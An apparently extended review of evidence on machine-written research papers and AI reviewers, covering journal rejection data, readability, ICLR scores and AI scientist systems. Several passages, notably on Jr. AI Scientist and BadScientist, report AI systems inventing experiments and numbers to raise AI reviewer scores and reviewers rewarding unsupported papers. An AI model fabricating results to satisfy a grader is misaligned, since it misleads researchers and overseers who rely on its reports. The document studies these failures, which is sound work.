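Machine-written papers came disproportionately from authors whose papers the journal rejected more often anyway. Among papers from the same quarter with equally readable abstracts, those scoring 100% had a desk-rejection rate 27 percentage points higher than those scoring 0. The difference fell to 19 points when the analysis accounted for whether all the authors worked in countries where English is not the main language. Editors desk-rejected papers from such teams 32 points more often than other papers, and these teams were nearly twice as likely as others to submit an abstract scoring above 70%.

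Country is a rough proxy for first language. But the difference in scores doesn't seem to come from Pangram misclassifying non-native English as machine text, because it scored the two groups almost equally before ChatGPT existed.

The online appendix to *More Versus Better* includes a stricter comparison, limited to first authors with at least two submissions. Across these authors, a score of 100% was associated with a desk-rejection rate 25 percentage points higher. When the team compared each author's papers only with one another, the difference fell to 5.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +17. Differences between authors therefore seem to explain most of the gap. The comparison is noisy, though, and errors in the scores matter more when an author's papers contain similar amounts of machine text.

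Experience with the journal explains little of the difference, since authors with more past submissions were only slightly less likely to submit heavily machine-written abstracts. Nobody measured how long authors worked on their papers, but there is a hint that time matters. Business schools that had responded most strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publication counts also increased their machine-assisted submissions more after ChatGPT's release, and authors under pressure to produce many papers may have less time for each.

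Selection of this kind can make machine-written papers worse on average even if machine writing improves every one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 strong papers deserve a 6 and 100 weak ones a 4, and that machine writing adds half a point to any paper. If the authors of 10 strong papers and 50 weak ones use a model, the averages are

$$\text{machine-written: } \frac{10 \times 6.5 + 50 \times 4.5}{60} = 4.83 \qquad \text{human-written: } \frac{90 \times 6 + 50 \times 4}{140} = 5.29$$

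The machine-written papers score almost half a point lower, although each is better than it would have been without the model. Using a model could also make a paper worse, because an author who hands over the writing may skip the thinking it requires. Gartenberg and colleagues consider both mechanisms plausible and acknowledge that they can't distinguish between them with their data.

### Machine-written abstracts are harder to read

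The journal's machine-written abstracts also scored worse on readability. The main measure was the Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier:

$$\text{reading ease} = 206.8 - 1.015 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

An abstract with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word scores about 12 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale. Word length affects the score more than sentence length does. Raising the average to 2.2 syllables per word lowers the score by 17 points, while lengthening the sentences to 30 words lowers it by only 5.

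Abstracts in the top band were about 1.3 standard deviations less readable than those in the lowest. Differences between authors explain much less here, because when the same author's papers were compared with one another, a score of 100% was still associated with a drop in readability of 0.9 to 1.1 standard deviations. Machine text also contained more jargon and abstract nouns such as "operationalization", but less hedging, fewer passive sentences and more specifics such as numbers.

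Differences in readability explain perhaps three or four of the 26 percentage points between the desk-rejection rates of the top and bottom bands. At equal levels of machine text, submissions whose abstracts were one standard deviation less readable were desk-rejected only two to three points more often.

If AI reviewers prefer text that is harder to read, they can't be rewarding clarity. They could still be rewarding regular structure or confident academic phrasing, neither of which the Flesch formula measures. The reduced hedging fits a preference for confident phrasing, since *Style over Substance?* reports lower scores for cautious wording. But Baumann and colleagues' GPT rewrites added hedging, so machine prose isn't always more confident.

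The formula is also a poor measure of clarity for experts, who may find a long technical term clearer than a short vague one. Several people who reviewed the *Organization Science* study doubted that the formula measured writing quality at all. In the *APRES* experiment, most raters with relevant training preferred the machine revision of a paper to the original. Perhaps the safest conclusion is that machine text uses longer words, which some readers find harder to read and others take as a sign of competence.

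Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked at that second reaction in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*. They used the same formula, with the sign reversed, to measure how complex the writing was in preprints from three large repositories. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but a lower chance among LLM-assisted papers. Scores from human reviewers at ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

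Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine prose often disguises weak research. The link between complex prose and weaker papers could also arise because the most complex LLM-assisted papers contain the most machine text, and the heaviest LLM users produce the weakest papers. Either way, complex prose is no longer a sign of merit in these papers. A model that learned from older papers to associate complex prose with merit would overrate machine-written manuscripts, though this is conjecture.

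### Scores at ICLR 2026

The ICLR 2026 data come from Pangram itself, which sells the detector and benefits when people worry about machine text. Emi converted the submissions to plain text, split each into segments and calculated the share that the detector flagged. In 61% of submissions, the text was mostly human. The lower scores for papers with more machine text appear only in a chart, from which Plagiarism Today read a difference of about one point between fully human and fully AI-generated papers. (The article describes the scores as out of five, but ICLR's scale goes up to 10.)

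AI-generated reviews make up 21% of the reviews in these averages, but human reviewers still scored AI-generated papers lower when those reviews are accounted for. If the AI-generated reviews scored both kinds of paper equally, the other reviews must have scored the AI-generated papers about 1.3 points lower to produce a one-point gap overall. If the AI-generated reviews scored them two points lower, the others must still have scored them about 0.7 points lower. Both estimates assume that the two kinds of paper received the same share of AI-generated reviews.

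Another detector supports the finding about papers. *MELD* also found lower ratings for the ICLR papers with the most machine-like abstracts.

The evidence on reviews is less consistent. Plagiarism Today reads Emi's chart as showing that fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of about 4.4, compared with 4.1 for human reviews. Emi infers that reviewers had let a model judge the paper, because using it only to polish the text would not change the average. Another possible explanation is that more generous reviewers are more likely to use a model. *MELD* found similar ratings in flagged and unflagged reviews from the same venue and year, but it examined only the summary at the start of each review. A reviewer can let a model write the summary and still choose the score themselves.

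At *Organization Science*, machine text in the reviews had no clear relation to whether the editors rejected a paper. Gartenberg and colleagues think editors may have ignored such reviews. Compared with other reviews of the same paper, and allowing for each reviewer's habits, machine-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. A reviewer that focuses less on data could miss the weaknesses that lead human experts to reject a paper.

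### Whether people dislike machine prose

Low human scores may also reflect a dislike of machine prose, regardless of the paper's content. If so, an AI reviewer that scored machine-written papers higher than people did could be rating them more fairly.

The *Organization Science* editors didn't see detector scores, but they might have recognized machine writing from the prose. Gartenberg and colleagues think the editors probably didn't, although the study didn't test this. The human reviewers of the invented conference abstracts did recognize machine prose, but they knew to expect it.

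Some organizers now openly object to machine writing. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes the track's requirement that authors write the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing or similar changes. The chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, largely on the basis of Pangram scores. They did not have to judge whether the arguments were good, so the rejections don't measure the quality of the submissions.

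ICLR's 2026 decisions are also hard to interpret because the organizers flagged papers with a lot of machine-written text to area chairs (ICLR, 2026, *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*). This is less of a problem for the scores that Emi analyzed, since ICLR announced the flagging only after such analyses had appeared. But the reviewers could already have read the authors' disclosures of LLM use.

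Several results count against a strong dislike of machine-written papers. At *Organization Science*, papers with light traces of machine text (scores of 15 to 30%) did at least as well as those scoring lower. When papers by the same authors were compared, only a small and uncertain penalty remained. The difference in rejection rates was also larger at the desk (19 points after allowing for country) than after review (about 7 points). Style could influence an editor's quick first look more than a careful review, or editors could have already removed the worst machine-written papers before review.

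Low human ratings of machine-written papers may simply reflect weak content. In *Science or Slop?*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured six faults common in AI-generated papers, such as figures that no other section mentions, citations with no stated connection to other work, and results without a concrete example. They also looked for these faults in ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025. Papers with more of them got lower human ratings for soundness and contribution as well as presentation, and were rejected more often in all nine years.

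Machine-like wording did not predict rejection in the same way. In most comparisons, three text detectors did worse than chance at separating rejected papers from accepted ones, because the accepted papers looked slightly more machine-like. Reviewers can therefore mark down the faults typical of AI-generated papers without reacting to the prose. But most of these papers predate ChatGPT, and reviewers may have come to dislike the style since then, as they learned to recognize it.

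## AI scientist papers screened by AI reviewers

AI scientist systems can write papers faster than people can review them, so developers often have a language model score the papers. The scores help developers decide which drafts to keep and whether a new version of the system is an improvement. If the reviewer favors machine writing, both decisions could be wrong.

The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls such checks "endogenous" because they come from inside the system that produces the paper. A proof assistant (software that verifies mathematical proofs) or a laboratory test can check a result without relying on a language model's judgment. For most machine learning papers, the nearest equivalent is rerunning the experiments, which reviewers rarely do.

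### The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer

One of the earliest such systems is The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe how it generates ideas, runs machine learning experiments, writes up the results and reviews its own paper. The last step is the job of the Automated Reviewer, which uses OpenAI's o4-mini and works as follows:

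1. Software extracts the text from the paper's PDF.
2. o4-mini reviews the text five times with the same prompt, based on the NeurIPS guidelines. Each review lists strengths and weaknesses, gives an overall score from 1 to 10 and recommends a decision.
3. o4-mini then acts as area chair, combining the five reviews into a final review and decision.

The team tested the reviewer by comparing its decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's. One set of 1,000 papers came from 2017 to 2024, so o4-mini might have seen the decisions in training. A second set came from 2025, after its training data ended. The human figures below come from the two-committee NeurIPS experiment described earlier, and they score one committee's decisions as if the other's were correct.

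| | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 | Human committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Plain accuracy | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| Share of rejected papers that it accepted | 45% | 52% | 17% |
| Share of accepted papers that it rejected | 17% | 17% | 52% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that a reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs on par with people because both score 66% on this measure. But they make opposite errors. The human committee rejected many papers that the other committee accepted, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the papers that ICLR rejected.

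The Automated Reviewer is therefore lenient toward human papers. ICLR accepted about 35% of the papers in the older set and 44% in the newer one. At the error rates in the table, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 58% and 66%. Its plain accuracy on the older set is 65%, the same as a reviewer would get by rejecting every paper.

False acceptances matter most when a venue has to screen many weak papers, and their rate depends heavily on the prompt. In a smaller test, telling the reviewer to reject when uncertain cut the share of rejected papers that it accepted from 45% to 18%, but raised the share of accepted papers that it rejected from 15% to 41%. Balanced accuracy rose only from 72% to 73%.

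### Why accuracy on human papers is not enough

The validation sets contained conference submissions, not papers by AI scientist systems. Some of the 2025 submissions probably included machine-written text, since Sharma, Joachims and Dean flagged 3.3% of ICLR 2025 papers as machine-assisted. That share is too small to affect the overall accuracy much.

As in the simulated conference, good results on human papers can hide a bonus for machine ones. Suppose a reviewer's score is

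$$\text{score} = \text{merit} + b \times \text{machine} + \text{error}$$

where *machine* is 1 for a machine-written paper and 0 for a human one, and *b* is the bonus for machine writing. On a set of human papers, *machine* is always 0, so *b* has no effect on the scores or the validation accuracy.

The signs of merit may also differ between human-written and machine-written papers. A complete, tidy manuscript by a person suggests careful work, so a reviewer can predict human decisions partly from presentation. But an AI scientist system can produce an equally tidy manuscript from a failed experiment. Liu and colleagues cite Beel and colleagues' independent evaluation of an early version of The AI Scientist, in which coding errors stopped five of twelve experiments. Four of the seven manuscripts from the remaining experiments contained wrong or invented numbers.

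The only reported comparison of the Automated Reviewer with outside human reviewers on machine-written papers covers three papers. Yamada and colleagues chose them from 37 write-ups for an ICLR 2025 workshop on negative results, checking that the ideas suited the workshop, that the code ran and implemented them correctly, and that the formatting was sound. They submitted the papers with the organizers' consent and without editing the text. The workshop's reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones.

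One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which put it above the average acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The organizers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two scored below the threshold. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The team judged that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard.

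The Automated Reviewer also rated all three papers below the conference bar when given its usual prompt. After the team adapted the prompt to a workshop's standards, the reviewer passed only the paper that the human reviewers had favored. This is encouraging, but a reviewer that passed one of the three at random would pick that paper a third of the time. The result is also weaker evidence if the team already knew the human scores when it changed the prompt. Three papers are far too few to detect a bonus of a few tenths of a point.

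### Rising scores for newer models

Yamada and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers produced with 11 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Papers from newer models scored higher (p < 0.00001 for the correlation), although each model's average is based on only three or six papers. The team expects the trend to continue as models improve.

In terms of the equation above, the rise in scores has two possible sources:

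$$\text{rise in score} = \text{rise in merit} + \text{rise in the bonus}$$

Newer models almost certainly write better papers, since older ones often failed to produce working code or a complete paper, which any competent reviewer would mark down. In one set of experiments with an earlier version of the system, papers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 2.97, those by GPT-4o 2.81 and those by Llama 3.1 405B only 1.3. The team ranked the models in the same order after reading the papers themselves. The gap of 1.7 points between Claude and Llama is several times larger than the gains of 0.25 to 0.45 points from rewriting human papers, so wording is unlikely to explain most of it.

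The bonus could have risen too. o4-mini belongs to the same generation as the newest models in the comparison, and if models give familiar phrasing higher scores, it may score their prose higher than that of GPT-3.5. This could account for differences of a few tenths of a point between models that do research equally well, but only if the newer models also wrote the text. One version of the system can use different models for coding and writing, and changing only the coding model would leave the prose style much the same.

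A second experiment helps separate the two sources. The team kept Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding model and varied how many experiments, from 2 to 16, the system could try in each of its last two stages. Scores rose with the number of experiments. A newer model's style can't explain the increase, because the model didn't change. The reviewer might have rewarded a longer list of results regardless of their quality, but the experiments were real, so some of the extra credit was probably deserved. Each setting again produced only six papers. The team reviewed each paper five times and treated the 30 scores as 30 samples, which makes the averages look more precise than they are.

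A direct test would have one model rewrite all the papers in the same style and then score them again. If the trend remained, better research would be the likely cause. Human experts could also score a sample of each model's papers without knowing which model wrote them.

### Agent Laboratory's 15 papers

*Agent Laboratory* (2025) includes a small comparison of this kind. It describes a research system whose reviewer is adapted from the one in *The AI Scientist* (2024). The original reviewer used GPT-4o and was 65% accurate on 500 papers from ICLR 2022, compared with 66% for humans.

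The system used each of three OpenAI models to write one paper on each of five questions, for a total of 15 papers. Ten PhD students then reviewed three papers each, using NeurIPS-style criteria.

| Model behind the paper | AI reviewer's average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| All | 6.1 | 3.8 |

*Agent Laboratory* gives a score of 5.9 for accepted NeurIPS papers. The AI reviewer's average was above that, while the human average was about two points below it. If the students' scores were right, the AI reviewer, which had matched people on human-written papers, scored machine-written papers 2.3 points too high.

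Most of this gap could be ordinary leniency. The AI reviewer scored no human-written papers in this comparison, but in the study by Sharma, Joachims and Dean, GPT-4o scored human-written ICLR papers 1.6 points higher than human reviewers did. The system also used an AI reviewer of the same type to score its drafts as it wrote, so the finished papers had already been selected for high scores. Any favoritism beyond these two effects may be small, and these data can't measure it.

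The AI and human reviewers also ranked the three models in opposite orders, but the differences are too small to establish a real reversal, which would be worrying for anyone who compares models by AI scores alone. Each human average comes from ten reviews. If the students' scores varied as much as those of ICLR reviewers, each average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest human averages.

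The AI reviewer and the students differed most on clarity, where the AI reviewer gave the papers 3.6 out of 4 and the students gave them 2.4. If the AI reviewer was responding only to good writing, it judged writing very differently from the students.

### A conference of AI authors and AI reviewers

The largest public collection of AI-led papers scored by both AI and human reviewers comes from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference that required an AI as first author. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organizers accepted 48 papers after considering both the AI and human reviews.

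| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average distance from the human score, top 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

All three reviewers had the same prompt, which the organizers had refined on human papers from ICLR, aiming for a high correlation with human scores. Correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so a reviewer that adds two points to every score correlates just as well. This may be why the same prompt produced averages almost two points apart.

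The table allows a rough estimate of the human scores. Gemini could give at most a 6, and its scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 on average, so the human average was about 3.3 or lower, unless Gemini scored some papers far below the expert. The AI reviewers had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.0, so by this estimate the AI average was at least 0.7 points higher.

Some of this difference comes from how the organizers chose the papers. A paper that reaches 4.0 was often somewhat lucky with its reviewers. Given the correlation of 0.48 between pairs of AI reviewers, a paper that just reached 4.0 would get about 3.8 from another panel of the same kind. Selection explains perhaps 0.2 points of the difference, and leniency or favoritism explains the rest. Without human-written papers in the pool, nobody can tell how much of the rest is favoritism.

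Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Human experts influenced the final decisions, so these figures don't show what the AI reviewers alone would have accepted. Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* page lists the AI scores, human scores and levels of AI involvement for individual papers. Researchers could use these to check whether the gap between AI and human scores grows with the amount of machine writing, or whether each AI reviewer gives higher scores to papers written by its own model.

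### Jr. AI Scientist

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, compared AI scores with what had happened in the experiments. Their system starts from a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement, and writes a new paper about it. The team scored these new papers with DeepReviewer, a model trained on structured reviews to assess papers as an expert would. Three selected papers averaged 5.75 out of 10, and all 18 drafts averaged 5.30. Papers by five earlier systems averaged between 2.75 and 4.50.

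The authors then checked the three selected papers against the code and results. They found irrelevant citations, claims that the figures did not support and descriptions of experiments that the system had never run. In one group of six drafts, they had selected a paper that scored 6 over drafts that scored 6.25 and 6.50. They found more false numbers and claims in the higher-scoring drafts.

Agents4Science rejected papers by an earlier version of the system. Its AI reviewers called the work technically sound but criticized its small improvements, modest novelty, lack of comparisons with other methods and thin theory. Miyai and colleagues accept these criticisms. The rejection shows that one AI reviewer's high score may not carry over to others. It doesn't show that AI and human reviewers disagree, since the criticisms came from AI reviewers.

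AI reviewers can also be harsher than people. DeepReviewer gave three papers by a version of The AI Scientist an average score of 2.75, with none above 3.25. These may be the three workshop submissions, since there were also three of those. If so, one of them is the paper that human reviewers scored 6.33. The workshop's lower standard may explain much of the difference.

*MLR-Bench* (2025) offers evidence against a large bias. It had two human experts and an LLM judge rate the same machine-written papers on five criteria. The LLM's ratings did not differ from the experts' ratings significantly more than the experts' differed from each other. With enough papers, this test should have revealed a large bias, but it could easily miss a small one. If individual ratings vary by one point around a paper's merit, two unbiased raters differ by 1.13 points on average. Adding 0.28 points to one rater's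 scores raises the average difference only to 1.15.

### How a small bonus changes who passes

A bonus of that size can still change many decisions. Suppose machine-written papers deserve scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 5.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the pass mark is 6. The share that passes is

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{6 - 5.6}{0.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.8) \approx 21\%$$

If the reviewer adds 0.28 points to every paper, the mean rises to 5.88 and the share becomes

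$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{6 - 5.88}{0.5}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.24) \approx 41\%$$

The pass rate nearly doubles, although no paper has improved.

If every paper in the pool is machine-written and gets the same bonus, their ranking stays the same. A developer who keeps the best ten of 100 drafts would choose the same ten with or without the bonus. The developer's only error would be to conclude that 41 drafts met the conference's standard when 21 did.

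When human and machine papers compete for the same places, the bonus changes which ones are accepted. Suppose 100 human papers and 100 machine papers have equal merit, with the same mean and spread as before, and a conference has room for 60. Without a bonus, it would accept about 30 of each. With a bonus of 0.28 points for the machine papers, it would accept about 40 machine papers and 20 human papers.

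Averaging more reviews reduces random noise but leaves any bonus that all the reviews share. The bonus then has more effect on the pass rate because the scores are closer together. If averaging narrowed the spread of scores from 0.5 to 0.35, the bonus would raise the pass rate at a mark of 6 from about 13% to 37%.

The ranking within an all-machine pool is reliable only if every paper gets the same bonus for machine writing. In the rewriting experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, papers rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 0.3 points higher than the same papers rewritten by GPT-5.5. A difference of that size between two AI scientist systems could come from their writing models rather than their research.

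### Reviewers that choose drafts and guide revisions

Systems often use the reviewer's scores to choose among drafts, which inflates the winner's score. Suppose a system writes six drafts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and half of the variance comes from merit and half from the reviewer's errors and preferences. The best of six scores is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.63 points. Half of that, about 0.32 points, is extra merit. The rest comes from flaws the reviewer missed or a style it favored.

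Feedback can do more damage than selection because the writing model uses it to decide what to add. In Miyai and colleagues' system, when an AI reviewer noted too few ablation studies, the writing model often invented some, and the score went up. The model still invented results when told not to. It did so less often when the team also gave it a well-organized summary of the real results, but it did not stop entirely.

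AppliedScientist, the system by Vats and colleagues, can answer such complaints more honestly by running new experiments. Its AI reviewer both guides and scores each revision, but is given only the current version and no earlier scores. To check whether the papers were being tailored to this reviewer, the team also scored the versions with Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI system that never gave AppliedScientist feedback.

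| | Guiding reviewer | Stanford Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the original papers | 5.37 | 5.50 |
| Average score of the best revisions | 6.53 | 6.15 |
| Gain | 1.16 | 0.65 |
| Papers scoring at least 6 before revision | 12 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Papers scoring at least 6 at their best revision | 30 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

A venue that used the guiding reviewer with a pass mark of 6 would accept all 30 papers, including 25 that ICLR had rejected. The outside reviewer's scores rose by a little more than half as much as the guiding reviewer's. The difference could come from revisions that suited only the guiding reviewer, or from the two reviewers using the scale differently.

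Both gains are somewhat too high because they use the best of five revisions. If a reviewer's scores for the same paper varied randomly by 0.3 points, the best of five reviews of an unchanged paper would be about 0.35 points above its average. Regression to the mean probably affected these results less than it affected the revised papers in *LLM-REVal*, because the team did not select these papers by their AI scores.

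Two results suggest that the improvement was partly real. Papers revised with a fixed prompt instead of reviews also accumulated machine-written text but improved much less, so a preference for machine prose alone can't explain the larger gain from reviews. The guiding reviewer also kept objecting to a lack of novelty, even in the last round. If it had simply been responding to better prose, those objections should have faded too.

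Vats and colleagues interpret the outside scores as evidence of "genuine gains in paper quality". Real experiments make that plausible, but both reviewers are AI systems, and a shared preference would raise both scores. Human reviewers would have to compare the original papers with the revisions to settle the question.

### When authors and reviewers adapt to each other

Over time, authors may learn what AI reviewers reward, and busy reviewers may rely more on AI. Liu and colleagues modeled this process as a game. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, which is meant to please reviewers, and exploratory research, which is riskier but more valuable. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and proxy assessment, which relies on signs of merit that are easy to check. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

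In the main example, Liu and colleagues assume these chances of acceptance:

| | Careful assessment | Proxy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance-oriented paper | 45% | 65% |
| Exploratory paper | 65% | 45% |

An accepted paper is worth 1 to its author. An acceptance-oriented paper costs 0.1 to produce, and an exploratory one costs 0.2. Under careful assessment, exploratory research pays better, at 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45 against 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35. Under proxy assessment, acceptance-oriented research pays better, at 0.55 against 0.25. If a share *y* of reviews uses proxy assessment, the two kinds of research pay equally when

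$$0.35 + 0.2y = 0.45 - 0.2y$$

which gives *y* = 0.25. Once more than a quarter of reviews rely on cheap signs of merit, authors gain by switching to acceptance-oriented work. The extra papers add to reviewers' workload, which makes proxy assessment more attractive to them. In the example, reviewers gain by switching once more than half of authors do acceptance-oriented research.

The community eventually settles into one of two stable states. In the first, nearly everyone does exploratory research and reviews carefully. In the second, nearly everyone does acceptance-oriented research and relies on proxies when reviewing. The conference accepts 65% of papers in both, so its publication counts can't show which state the community is in. But Liu and colleagues assume that an accepted exploratory paper has a scientific value of 1 and an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has a value of 0.6.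 The value per submission is then 0.65 in the first state and 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 in the second, which is 40% lower.

Leaving the bad state is hard because neither authors nor reviewers gain by changing alone. In the example, recovery is certain if independent careful reviews decide more than 75% of papers, or if careful reviewers receive a reward greater than 0.2. A temporary reward can also work if it lasts until enough authors and reviewers have changed. But if writing becomes easy enough that acceptance-oriented authors can submit twice as many papers, the good state is no longer stable.

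These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast for any conference. The loss of value also depends on the value assumed for acceptance-oriented papers. If that value were 1.2, the supposedly bad state would produce 0.78 per submission, more than the good state.

The model represents favoritism as a change in the chances of acceptance. The example assumes that proxy assessment raises these chances by 20 percentage points for acceptance-oriented papers and lowers them by 20 for exploratory ones. By the pass-mark calculation above, a bonus of 0.28 points could produce the increase but, with a fixed pass mark, not the decrease. If only the increase occurred, authors would switch when half of reviews used proxy assessment, rather than a quarter. A modest bonus could therefore still sustain the cycle, but it would be harder to start.

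### Finding errors and assigning scores

A reviewer whose scores are unreliable can still find real problems. At Agents4Science, AI reviewers noticed that one paper reported a statistic as 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table, and that another named two different genes as its best biomarker.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for this ability. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human.

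The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of their criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. The AI reviewers also had an advantage because their instructions limited them to five criticisms per paper, so they could leave out weaker points. Human reviews averaged almost nine.

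This result is compatible with Alharbi's finding that AI reviewers missed most of the errors planted in manuscripts, because a reviewer can be right about most of the problems it raises and still overlook many others. Kim, Yoon and colleagues mainly measured the quality of the criticisms. Their reviewers were also newer models that could read the submitted code and supplementary files.

The study doesn't test whether the same models give fair scores, because the scientists rated criticisms rather than verdicts. All 82 papers eventually appeared in good journals, so the sample included no hopeless submissions. The study also didn't compare human-written papers with machine-written ones.

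Pairs of AI reviewers raised the same issues 21% of the time, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Because their judgments are less independent, the AI reviewers on a panel may all miss the same flaw or favor the same prose.

Liu and colleagues cite BadScientist, a study by Jiang and colleagues in which AI systems wrote papers without running any experiments. LLM reviewers accepted up to 82% of these papers. Some reviewers raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it a passing score.

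Seeing how the research was done may help reviewers more than judging the manuscript better. Liu and colleagues also describe an audit by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, who looked for hidden faults such as leaked test data and selective reporting in work by AI scientist systems. An auditor classified papers correctly 53.7% of the time from the manuscript alone and 81.5% of the time with the records of how the system had done the research. AI scientist systems can save their code and logs automatically, so a venue could require both with every submission.
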